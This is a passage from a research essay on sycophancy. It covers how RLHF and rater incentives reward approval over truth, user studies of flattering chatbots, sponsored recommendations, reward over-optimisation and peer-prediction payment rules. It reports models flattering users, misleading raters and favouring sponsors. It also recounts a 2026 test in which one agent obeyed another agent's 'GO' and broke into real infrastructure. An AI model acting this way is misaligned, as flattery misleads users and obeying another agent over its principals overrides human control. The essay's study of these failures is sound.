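The sender in the game also knows the state, whereas a model may have no reliable information about the question. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that RLHF produces indifference to truth, not an intention to deceive. One example is a model that has no access to shipping records but confidently estimates when a parcel will arrive. A receiver who looks for a motive to mislead may find none and therefore trust the estimate.

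Raters can mark down a claim they recognise as false, so training does favour truth to that extent, and DeVilling overstates his case when he claims that truth plays no part in the reward. But training can still reward false claims when raters don't recognise the error, or when they notice it but like the answer for other reasons.

Raters also have a different task from the receivers in most experiments. Thaler paid his receivers for accurate beliefs about whether a message was true, but a rater usually reports which answer she prefers, and seldom earns more for being right about the facts. A high rating for a false answer may mean that she believed it, or that she found it clear and polite and didn't check. The person who rates an answer in training is often not the person who later relies on the model, so even a careful user may receive messages shaped by raters who didn't check the facts.

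### What raters preferred and what they missed

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) reported early evidence that ratings reward agreement. In existing data on which of two answers people preferred, an answer was more likely to be chosen if it matched the user's views. People and reward models also sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. As the table shows, such a preference can distort a model considerably if it is common enough, but not if most raters still choose the correct answer.

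In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers to questions about a long text or to programming problems were correct. The answers came from a model before or after RLHF. RLHF did not make the answers more accurate, but it raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

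That is strong evidence that approval can rise without accuracy rising, but weaker evidence that raters overlooked the incentive. Suppose 60 percent of a model's answers are right, and training makes the wrong ones indistinguishable from the right ones. A rater who understands this, and has to choose between "right" and "wrong", should still accept every answer, so her error rate on wrong answers would be 100 percent. She could show that she had allowed for the training only by reporting a lower confidence, such as 60 percent.

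On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

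OpenAI's routine tests before the release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy, and it released the new version.

The trial with users was a poor safeguard because it relied on much the same judgements as the new reward. If users give agreeable answers a thumbs-up without discounting them for being agreeable, they will probably also prefer the more agreeable of two versions of the model. The expert testers' doubts suggest that some people noticed a change, but their impressions were given less weight than users' measured approval.

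Sycophancy persisted after that update. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, without special instructions. On two-choice questions about language research, the model chose the user's stated view 71.7 percent of the time, while an impartial model would average 50 percent. A model would match the user's view equally often if it echoed the user on 43 percent of the questions and answered the rest independently of the user's view.

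### How users rate models that take their side

Later experiments had people rate sycophantic answers directly. The most detailed are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). In two of its three experiments, participants imagined being a person in a personal dispute posted on a Reddit forum, whose readers had judged that person to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either took the person's side or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, participants described a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o over eight turns.

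| Estimated effect of a sycophantic reply, in scale points | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute, with the source labelled (801 people) | Own dispute, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
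| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

On scales of seven or eight points, the effects on trust were modest, about 6 to 9 percent in the first and third experiments, but they were positive every time. A developer who trained a model on any of these ratings would reward the sycophantic reply.

Participants also seem to have rarely seen the replies as one-sided. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in the preprint of the same title that people described the adviser as objective or fair about equally often whether or not it was sycophantic.

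These comparisons leave out a neutral adviser because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people often read neutral replies as approval. In the live chat, the alternative to the sycophantic model was instructed to treat the participant's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference in ratings may reflect a dislike of being condemned. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) instead compares a supportive model with one that presents several perspectives and, in two of its studies, also with one that challenges the user.

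In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), people failed even more clearly to see bias. Across three experiments, 3,285 participants discussed political topics such as gun control with chatbots that either supported or challenged their views. They saw the supportive chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, and they preferred the supportive ones.

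The conversations also changed participants' opinions slightly. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that sycophantic chatbots made attitudes 2.7 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.0 points, while chatbots that challenged users made attitudes 2.3 points less extreme. A chatbot with no special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, so these results don't show that every commercial model has this effect.

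Rathje and colleagues separated praise from facts in their third experiment, which had 1,183 participants (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*). Users' enjoyment depended mainly on validation, but the effect on their attitudes came mainly from one-sided facts. A user who discounts compliments may therefore fail to discount the facts that change her mind. To do so, she would need to ask which facts the chatbot had left out. Enke's participants often failed to do that in a much simpler task, averaging only the numbers they saw.

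### How much flattery wins approval

People do not always give higher ratings to more flattering models. Naveed and Fain randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed one version to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic, and gave the fourth no special instructions.

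In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended up right 82 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the ordinary version and 9 percent for the strongly sycophantic one. But participants trusted the accuracy-first version less than the ordinary one, with average ratings of 3.7 and 4.3 on a five-point scale, and found it less respectful and less satisfying than any of the three alternatives.

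The strongly sycophantic version did not get significantly better ratings than the ordinary one. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small difference, but *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found something similar. Its participants judged replies, ranging from critical to extremely flattering, to personal and work conflicts. They recognised the more sycophantic replies as such, and they thought better of neutral or affirming replies than of either critical or openly sycophantic ones.

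People therefore discount flattery that is obvious enough. Training on their ratings would then favour moderate affirmation, which they like and are less likely to notice. Earlier training could already have moved an ordinary model close to the level of affirmation people like best, which may be why making it more sycophantic brought no benefit in Naveed and Fain's study.

Naveed and Fain's results don't show that people knowingly chose inaccurate answers, because the policy questions had no correct answers and accuracy was tested on different questions. The instructions changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so participants may have disliked its tone. In another experiment, 198 people used the same versions for feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions.

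### When agreement deserves trust

Someone who trusts a model more after it agrees with her isn't necessarily making a mistake. Suppose she is 80 percent sure of her view and thinks the model is equally likely to be good (right 90 percent of the time) or useless (answering at random). A good model would agree with her 74 percent of the time and a useless one 50 percent. By Bayes' rule, she should put the chance that the model is good at 60 percent if it agrees and 34 percent if it disagrees. Similar reasoning could lead people to consider a supportive chatbot less biased than a challenging one.

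Her reasoning fails if the model agrees with everyone, because she then learns nothing from its agreement about the model's quality or her own view. In the RLHF example, the trained model agrees with a wrong user more than half of the time but never contradicts one who is right, so she should discount its agreement and fully believe it when it disagrees. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments saw bias when a model disagreed with them, not when it agreed.

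Commercial models agree with users too often for their support to be strong evidence that the user is right, though they are far from agreeing with everyone. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit disputes in which readers had blamed the person asking. The models sided with that person in 51 percent of cases on average. If half of all people who ask are in the wrong, and a model supports 51 percent of them and everyone who is in the right, a person it supports should be about 66 percent confident that she is right.

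Even so, the imagined disputes cannot show whether participants discounted the replies too little, because Cheng and colleagues chose disputes in which GPT-4o had contradicted the forum's verdict. This is like testing bicycle buyers only on bad bicycles that the seller had praised. A buyer with the correct belief of 0.625 would still be too optimistic about every one. The experiments show that sycophantic replies can mislead people, but participants might have been misled even if they had allowed correctly for how often models take the user's side.

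*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how people can become more certain without getting closer to the truth. It adapts a classic puzzle in which people try to find the hidden rule behind sets of three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6. Suppose the true rule is "any rising numbers", but a participant suspects "numbers that rise by two" and considers the two rules equally likely. An agreeable assistant shows her 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24.

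If she thinks these are random examples of the true rule, and one in ten rising sets goes up by two, each example multiplies the odds on her theory by ten, so two examples take her from 50 to 99 percent sure. But if the assistant picked the examples to suit her theory, it would have shown her the same ones under either rule, so she should still be at 50 percent. She can do the arithmetic correctly and still be overconfident if she is wrong about how the assistant chose the examples.

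Among the experiment's 557 participants, an ordinary language model suppressed discovery and inflated confidence about as much as one explicitly told to be sycophantic. The participants' overconfidence is consistent with treating selected examples as random, but it doesn't show whether they would have corrected for the selection if they had known about it.

### Assistants with something to sell

Oktar and colleagues' participants knew about the adviser's commission, so they could allow for it, but someone using an AI assistant may not know that the model was rewarded in training for giving some answers rather than others.

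The incentive may also come from a particular service's instructions rather than from training. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier study of 23 leading models. When the company running the assistant gently encouraged it to favour a sponsor, most of the models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. A user who had learned to trust the same model elsewhere would have no reason to expect this.

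*Just Ask for a Table* also tested short user prompts as a remedy. The most effective one cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero for two OpenAI models. Asking for a different message worked where discounting the original might not have, much as Anbarci and colleagues' receivers did better when they could question the senders. A discount alone wouldn't have told the traveller about the cheaper flight. But the prompt can help her only if she suspects a problem or happens to ask in the right way.

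People worry about hidden advertising in models' answers. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports an April 2025 survey of 48 people, in which 65 percent considered advertisements in these answers unacceptable and 4 percent considered them acceptable. Some feared they would not notice them. The survey is small, and people who worry about advertising in general may still trust a particular hotel recommendation, like the patients who suspected other doctors but not their own.

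*LLMAdBench* (2026) collects people's preferences between answers with advertisements in different positions, with and without a "sponsored" label. It points out that an advertisement within an answer may read more smoothly without a label and feel intrusive with one. If so, training a model on such preferences could reward it for concealing advertisements.

Preferences between labelled and unlabelled answers don't measure how much less users trust a recommendation when they know it is paid for. To measure that, an experimenter could show everyone the same hotel recommendation, tell a random half that the assistant earns a commission, and ask everyone how likely the hotel is to be the best choice. To judge whether the informed half lowered their estimates enough, she would also need to know how often a commission changes what the assistant recommends.

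### What warnings change

People can distrust AI advice and still be influenced by it. In Cheng and colleagues' second experiment, an AI wrote all of the replies, but some participants were told that their reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. The AI label lowered the rated quality by 0.64 points and trust in the adviser's integrity by 1.09 points. But sycophantic replies increased participants' belief that they were in the right by about as much under either label, and the difference was not statistically significant.

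A warning about sycophancy might work better than a label that only discloses that the adviser is an AI. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested this with 2,610 people who asked a chatbot for advice on personal conflicts. Throughout the conversation, a banner disclosed that the adviser was an AI, warned that it was sycophantic, or warned about both its sycophancy and the harm this could do. A control group saw no banner.

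The warnings changed how people saw the chatbot and reduced their dependence on it, but did not make them less susceptible to its influence. This resembles the dice-lottery experiments, in which people followed advice they distrusted. Social pressure is a less likely explanation here, since no adviser loses a prize when someone ignores a chatbot. Instead, once people have read an argument that they are right, they may find it hard to disregard, as Cain and Moore's students found it hard to disregard a number.

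A warning that changes how raters perceive a chatbot might be useful for RLHF even if the chatbot still influences them. A rater who has read the warning may give a sycophantic answer a lower score even as she moves towards its conclusion, and the model is trained on the score. But she might also mark down every answer from a chatbot with a warning, including the accurate ones. If she compared two such answers, this general distrust would cancel out and leave the reward unchanged.

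Warning raters that a model is sycophantic also spares them the hardest part of the reasoning. If they learn only that training rewarded approval, they have to work out for themselves that the model may agree with them too readily. Thaler's receivers had to make a similar inference, and their ratings hardly changed.

No study yet appears to have directly tested whether raters can allow for what a model was rewarded for. Cheng, Rathje, Naveed and their colleagues varied how the model behaved, not what participants knew about its training. Their results show that people can be misled, but not why. Participants may not have known what training rewards, or they may have known but failed to see what followed from it. Some may have understood both and still given a high rating because they enjoyed the conversation and nobody asked them whether the answer was true.

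A direct test would use questions with known answers and two versions of a model, one trained on approval and the other on accuracy. Experimenters would tell only some raters which reward had shaped the answers they saw. All raters would report how likely each answer was to be true, and be paid for accurate beliefs. They would separately report how much they liked each answer. Using the numbers from the RLHF example, with the untrained model's figures standing in for the accuracy-trained version, informed raters should be 19 points less confident when the approval-trained model agrees with a user, and no less confident when it contradicts one. Raters who marked down both kinds of answer equally would have become more suspicious of the model without understanding its incentive.

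## Do developers allow for how human raters are paid and questioned?

When a rater evaluates something for a developer, she is the sender and the developer is the receiver. Her incentives depend on the rating scheme, which includes the question she answers, the scale or comparison she uses, and what she and the rated party earn from the result. Developers have an advantage over most receivers because they chose the scheme and know what it rewards.

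Developers seem to make little allowance for how raters are paid and questioned. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, write that engineering teams usually treat raters' answers as the gold standard, and that quality control relies on an honour code or on cumbersome checks by experts. This is their impression of the industry rather than a survey finding. But an ordinary reward model is a credulous receiver, because it has no term for raters' incentives and fits scores to their choices regardless of how they were paid.

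### What each scheme rewards

Suppose a rater earns 50 cents per comparison. She makes $6 an hour if she takes five minutes to read both answers carefully, and $30 an hour if she skims them in one minute. If the rate per comparison doubled, skimming would still pay five times as much as careful reading.

Workers give mixed accounts of how pay affects their work. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) surveyed people who do small tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Bonuses would make 73 percent of them try harder, they said, and 49 percent said the same of higher pay. One explained that extremely high pay makes people rush to finish as many items as possible before other workers take them. In an experiment with 800 workers, *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) found that both higher pay and performance bonuses improved results. However, the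 task was to spot differences, and an employer can check those answers much more easily than which of two essays a rater really preferred.

A time limit can force even a conscientious rater to skim. Wen and colleagues gave raters only a few minutes per answer, but they compared models, not time limits, so their experiment doesn't show how much a longer limit would have helped.

Forcing raters to choose between two answers can make them appear to have a preference that none of them holds. Suppose raters see no difference in 40 percent of pairs and pick the longer answer in those. If the longer answer wins half of the remaining pairs, it wins 70 percent of all comparisons, although no rater thinks that length matters. An "about the same" button would fix this if raters used it honestly, but it would also let tired raters avoid reading.

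Bonuses for agreeing with other raters distort reports more directly. *Learning to Incentivize* (2016) describes two versions, which reward a worker for matching either one other worker or the majority of the others. Suppose a rater is 60 percent sure that answer A is better but expects 70 percent of other raters to choose B, perhaps because B is longer and sounds more confident. Under either version, the rater is more likely to earn the bonus by choosing B.

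| What earns a 10-cent bonus | Expected bonus for reporting A | Expected bonus for reporting B |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better answer | 6.0 cents | 4.0 cents |
| Matching one other rater | 3.0 cents | 7.0 cents |
| Matching the majority of five others | 1.6 cents | 8.4 cents |

Under either agreement bonus, she earns more by reporting B. If every rater shares her doubts and expectations, B can win nearly every comparison even though they all lean towards A.

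Real workers respond to agreement bonuses less predictably than this. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, compared various social and financial incentives on a content-analysis task. According to Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014), in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, schemes based on agreement worked best in that study, but the possible answers were about equally common, so workers had no popular answer to fall back on. People do seem to exploit a more popular answer when there is one. Faltings and colleagues cite an online game that rewarded players for giving an image the same label as a partner, and players learned to use very common labels.

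Test questions with known answers can have the same problem. They are meant to reward being right, but the "known" answer often comes from earlier raters. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), for example, chose four test questions from items on which raters had already agreed closely. Such items are a fair way to catch someone who isn't reading, but a rater who can't tell them from the other questions has some reason to give the popular answer to every question.

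Adding test questions helps less when raters can respond by putting in less effort. Suppose a rater needs 80 percent to earn a bonus and would get 90 percent right with full effort. If she relaxes a little, she gets 85 percent right. With 10 test questions, this lowers her chance of passing by 11 points, from 93 to 82 percent. With 100 questions, it lowers her chance by only about 7 points, because luck matters less and she can aim closer to the pass mark. Liu and colleagues show that the developer has to adjust the pass mark and the bonus as the number of questions grows. Even then, uncertainty about who will pass shrinks far more slowly than it would if raters' effort were fixed.

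That result assumes that raters calculate their best response to the incentives. Liu and colleagues also ran an experiment with 90 real raters to compare two kinds of test question. Ordinary-looking tests were comparisons on which a reward model was very confident, while instructed tests contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". Raters who passed all the ordinary-looking tests were more accurate on other questions than those who failed any, and this gap was larger than the one for instructed tests, so the ordinary-looking tests were better at identifying careless raters. The comparison doesn't show that a bonus for passing them makes raters more careful. And because a reward model picked these tests, a developer who used them could be paying raters to share that model's biases, such as a confident preference for long answers.

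### Optimising against ratings taken literally

Suppose 60 percent of raters privately prefer A, but an agreement bonus leads 70 percent to report B. Under the earlier RLHF formulas with β = 0.25, a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer would give B 16 percent of the time after training on honest reports, and 97 percent of the time after training on the distorted ones. The reward model fits its data perfectly in both cases.

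Real reward models also make errors of their own, which training exploits. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained other reward models on its choices. As they optimised harder against one of these models, the gold model's scores for the outputs rose at first and then fell.

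Their formula for the gain in the gold score is *d*(*u* − *v* ln *d*). Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far training has moved the model from its earlier behavior, and *u* and *v* are constants that depend on the reward model. The formula implies that the gain peaks at ln *d* = *u*/*v* − 1 and returns to zero at ln *d* = *u*/*v*. So whatever the constants are, a developer loses the entire gain by training until *d* is about 2.7 times its value at the peak.

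Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the answering model directly on comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's judgments in place of human preferences, found that these methods have the same problem and that the same formula fits them well.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best stopping point depends on the number of ratings. In their model, the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove that the gain from training can't exceed either of two limits:

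σ√(2*K*) and σ√(2 ln(1 + 2*pM*))

*K* is the KL divergence the developer allows, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. The first limit applies because a model that stays close to its earlier behavior can't be very selective. The second applies because *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* answers and provide no information about the rest. Once *K* is well above ln(*pM*), further training can only fit the model to the reward model's mistakes.

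In their experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons to much smaller ones. The highest gold score each small model could produce rose roughly in line with √(ln *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since √(ln *M*) increases by only 40 percent over the whole range. A formula with ln *M* fitted almost as well for the smallest model, so the exact curve is less certain than the diminishing returns.

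All three studies used a model's verdicts as the standard, so no rater had anything to gain from a false report. Aouad and colleagues added random noise that changed a third of the labels, and the growth pattern remained. But random mistakes average out as ratings accumulate, while a payment scheme pushes most reports in the same direction, so a developer who collects more ratings under the same scheme reproduces the distortion more precisely.

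### Subtracting length and style

Public leaderboards such as Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, and automatic benchmarks such as AlpacaEval try to subtract the effect of length from their rankings. Arena can also adjust for formatting. In a simple version, the analyst fits

log-odds that A wins = (*s*_A − *s*_B) + *g* × (length of A − length of B)

and then ranks models by *s* alone. Suppose model A beats model B in 64 percent of comparisons, which is a log-odds of 0.58, and its longer answers account for 0.40 of that. The remaining 0.18 corresponds to winning 54 percent.

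The adjustment can remove too much. If half of the length effect comes from explanations that readers need, the fair figure is 59 percent. The regression can't separate useful length from padding, because both make longer answers win. An experimenter could separate them by padding some answers and measuring how much raters' choices change.

This correction estimates a distortion but doesn't change raters' incentives. A rater paid by the item still gains from skimming and picking the longer answer. The correction does change developers' incentives, because padding no longer improves a model's ranking. Developers could still switch to another feature that impresses voters but isn't in the formula.

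Correcting for length in training is less promising. In the 2024 study of direct methods, a length correction changed the trade-off between quality and distance from the original model, but it did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Length was probably only one of the simple features that training could exploit.

### Estimating each rater's reliability

Liu and colleagues describe two ways to include the rater's effort in the model. In one, she reads carefully with probability θ and otherwise chooses at random. If careful raters prefer A with probability *p*, she reports A with probability

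θ*p* + (1 − θ)/2

With θ = 0.6 and *p* = 0.8, A wins 68 percent of the time. A developer who knows θ can subtract 0.2 from 0.68 and divide by 0.6 to recover *p*. In the other version, θ multiplies the difference between the two answers' scores, so careless raters make good and bad answers look more alike than they are.

Both versions assume that careless raters choose at random. Suppose instead that they pick the longer answer whenever they aren't reading, and that careful raters are evenly split. The longer answer then wins 70 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4). A developer who still assumes random choice would correct this to (0.70 − 0.20)/0.6, or 83 percent, which is further from the careful raters' 50 percent than the uncorrected figure.

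Reliability estimates can also penalise unusual tastes. Many comparisons have no correct answer, so a rater who honestly prefers blunt answers may look much like one who isn't paying attention. This problem arises in *Users as Annotators* (2025), which collects comparisons from ordinary, unvetted and unpaid users. It uses gaps in performance between models to estimate the quality of each user's comparisons, then filters and weights the data accordingly. A user who has good reasons to prefer the weaker model's answers could lose influence.

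Estimating θ doesn't make a rater read more carefully unless her pay or future work depends on the estimate. If it does, she has an incentive to look reliable, and the developer needs to be sure that she can't look reliable without being reliable.

### Paying for honest reports

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that compare raters' reports with one another but try to make honesty the most profitable strategy. The simplest to explain is the peer truth serum that Faltings and colleagues tested. It pays a bonus only for a match, like an agreement bonus, but divides the bonus by how common the answer usually is:

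bonus for a matching answer = *c* / (usual share of that answer)

The rater in the earlier example leans towards A but expects 70 percent of others to choose B. Suppose B is the longer answer, raters usually choose the longer answer 80 percent of the time, and *c* is 2 cents. A match on B then pays 2.5 cents and a match on A pays 10. She earns an average of 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 cents if she reports B and 0.3 × 10 = 3 cents if she reports A, so she earns more by answering honestly.

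If raters usually chose the longer answer only 60 percent of the time, B would earn her 2.3 cents and A only 1.5, so she would again do better to misreport. The rule rewards an answer that becomes more likely than its usual share once the rater has seen the question. This is often the answer she believes, but not always.

The developer also has to know which bias to correct. If the rule used only the labels A and B, and the order of the answers was random, raters would choose each label about half the time. The peer truth serum would then be an ordinary agreement bonus.

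Faltings and colleagues tested the idea by asking Mechanical Turk workers to count the 34 cameras, phones and similar devices in a photograph of a crowd. Some first read the misleading claim that such images contained 60 on average, while others read that they contained 34.

| Payment | Error of the average answer, no hint | Misleading hint | Accurate hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 5 cents | 1.1 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
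| 1 cent plus an agreement bonus | 0.3 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| 1 cent plus a peer truth serum bonus | – | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Bayesian truth serum | 7.2 | 11.7 | 8.2 |

The peer truth serum almost eliminated the effect of the misleading hint. The agreement bonus did not make that effect worse, although the theory might suggest it would. When workers got a fixed 1 cent and no bonus, the misleading hint produced an error of 2.8, so the apparent benefit of the agreement bonus could be chance.

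Part of the success may be due to the instructions, which said that a match near the current average would earn 1 cent and a match elsewhere would earn 6. Workers may have inferred that the average was suspect, though the instructions did no visible harm when it was correct. Each scheme also ran in its own batches, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

The Bayesian truth serum, a more elaborate payment rule, also asks people to predict what others will say. It can encourage honesty only in people who understand it, and 28.5 percent of workers found that version of the task difficult, compared with 9 percent for the simpler schemes. It had the largest errors of these four schemes, whatever hint workers read.

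Paying people to match one another can make honest people less honest. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues recruited more than 3,000 people for a game in which each player secretly received one of two kinds of candy and then claimed to have one or the other. Under one peer prediction rule, which based pay on how players' reports compared, players earned an average of $0.91 if everybody told the truth, but $1.20 or $1.50 if everybody always named the same candy. When coordinating paid better than honesty, most players coordinated and their reports became uninformative. Changing the payments so that coordinating paid less than honesty stopped the coordination but did not make players truthful. Without peer prediction, most players told the truth consistently.

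Faltings and colleagues object that this was a repeated game that required no real effort. Its players also saw a summary of one another's past claims and were told in the instructions that misreporting was acceptable. Raters who work alone on different questions would find it harder to coordinate. But each of them could separately discover the rule "always choose the longer answer," which saves them the trouble of reading.

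Later researchers have tried to repair these weaknesses. Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca (2016), in *Incentives for effort in crowdsourcing using the peer truth serum*, present a more general version of the rule and report an experiment that supports its theoretical properties. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, address a problem that arises when employers convert scores into pay. Suppose honesty gives a rater a score of 5 for certain, while another strategy gives her 0 or 9 with equal chances. Honesty has the higher average, but if only scores above 8 earn a bonus, she can earn it only with the other strategy. Zhang and colleagues look for rules under which honesty gives at least as good a chance of reaching any score as any other strategy, so that it remains the best choice however pay rises with the score. They find that no existing rule achieves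 this without strong assumptions, and prove that a new one does for questions with two possible answers.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to the models themselves. An answer earns points if seeing it helps a judge predict another participant's answer. If it raises the judge's probability for the other answer from 0.2 to 0.4, it earns ln(0.4/0.2), or about 0.69. An answer that doesn't help the judge's prediction earns zero, however agreeable it is. A developer who trained on this score would no longer be rewarding approval, though participants with the same misconception could still help the judge predict one another's answers.

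### Raters who want to change the model

Some raters may care more about what the model will say than about money. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists ideological motives alongside inattention as reasons to doubt ratings. A rater with ideological motives may misreport even if she is paid a flat wage and reads every word.

Standard RLHF gives raters an opportunity to help the option they favor by misreporting their other preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that standard RLHF implicitly combines conflicting preferences by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many others it beats. If a rater prefers A to B and B to C, and B is A's main rival, she can help A by falsely reporting that she prefers C to B, which lowers B's score.

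*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under one recent method of learning from raters who disagree, a single strategic rater can make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. She does this by exaggerating her preference on a feature that nobody cares about but that affects which answers the model gives.

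A method is strategyproof if no rater can ever gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible average benefit for *k* raters. With ten raters, such a method can lose nine-tenths of the benefit an honest group could have had. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options.

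They avoid this result by restricting the problem and accepting a small remaining incentive to misreport. Their method estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature, and then chooses cautiously among the models that the estimates allow. As a simplified example of why the median helps, suppose five raters want caution levels of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in medical answers. If the developer uses the average, which is 3, the fifth rater can raise it to 5, the level she wants, by reporting 15. The median is also 3, but it stays there whatever number above 3 she reports.

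Using the median removes most of the incentive to exaggerate without estimating who is lying, but it also ignores how strongly raters feel. If four raters see no need for a warning and the fifth is a pharmacist who knows that the dose is dangerous, her report has no more effect on the median than an exaggeration would. Like Frankel and Kartik's search engine, the developer gives up some real information to discourage distortion.

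Another approach, which Kleine Buening and colleagues attribute to Hao and Duan, gives more weight over time to raters who prove accurate, so raters who misreport lose influence. This requires a way to find out who was accurate, which may not exist for contested questions.

The results on Borda counts and strategyproof methods show what a determined rater could do, but they don't measure how often paid raters try. A rater who compares a few hundred answers among hundreds of thousands may see no chance of influencing the model, or may not know how the developer combines the ratings. To measure how often raters try, an experimenter could give them a known stake in the trained model's answers, tell a random half how their reports will affect the model, and compare both groups' reports with preferences they had stated when nothing depended on them.

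## Do language models discount motivated messages they receive?

A developer can look up how its raters were paid, but a language model reading a web page for a user often has to infer from the text alone who is speaking and what they stand to gain.

People now use language models to compare advertised products, negotiate with other AI agents and grade other models' answers. In each case, someone may gain and the user may lose if the model takes a message at face value. Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues describe an extreme case in *Under the Influence* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. One agent had reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure, but when another agent wrote "GO" on their shared message board, the first agent treated this as authorization and ran the code.

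### Imagined advisers and real advertisements

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, gave ten language models the imagined recommendations that Oktar and colleagues had given people, with the same range of advisers and bonuses. Each language model rated the recommended option. In separate conversations, it rated how trustworthy each adviser was and how attractive each bonus was. The researchers put the adviser and bonus ratings into Oktar and colleagues' rational model and compared its predictions with the language model's rating of the option. The test measures whether a language model's trust in a recommendation is consistent with its own view of the adviser.

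GPT-4o did best, with a correlation of 0.91, and three other large models scored between 0.79 and 0.88. Three small open models scored between 0.29 and 0.61. The early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also did worse: o1 and o3-mini scored about 0.7 and DeepSeek-R1 only 0.33. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.79 in the role of the advice's recipient, but −0.14 when helping a user who had received the advice, which is the more common task for an assistant.

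Wu and colleagues then took 300 paid promotions from YouTube videos, removed the brand names, and asked three of the models about the product, the channel and the sponsorship deal.

| Average correlation with the rational model | Imagined advisers | YouTube promotions | YouTube promotions, with a prompt about motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
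| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The prompt in the last column asked the language model to consider why the channel was recommending the product, especially the channel's intentions and incentives. The prompt helped significantly in 8 of 12 combinations of model and question format, but the correlations stayed far below those for imagined advisers. Wu and colleagues think other details in the transcripts distracted the language models, since the rational model generally fitted short transcripts better than long ones.

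The low correlations don't show that the models failed to discount the advertisements. All of these channels had sponsors, whereas the imagined credit card bonuses ranged from $0 to $1,000. A language model that sensibly discounted every advertised product by the same amount could have a correlation close to zero, because the rational model would have little variation to explain. When Wu and colleagues split the transcripts by length, several correlations were zero to fifteen decimal places. Real ratings would almost never produce that unless one of the two series barely varied.

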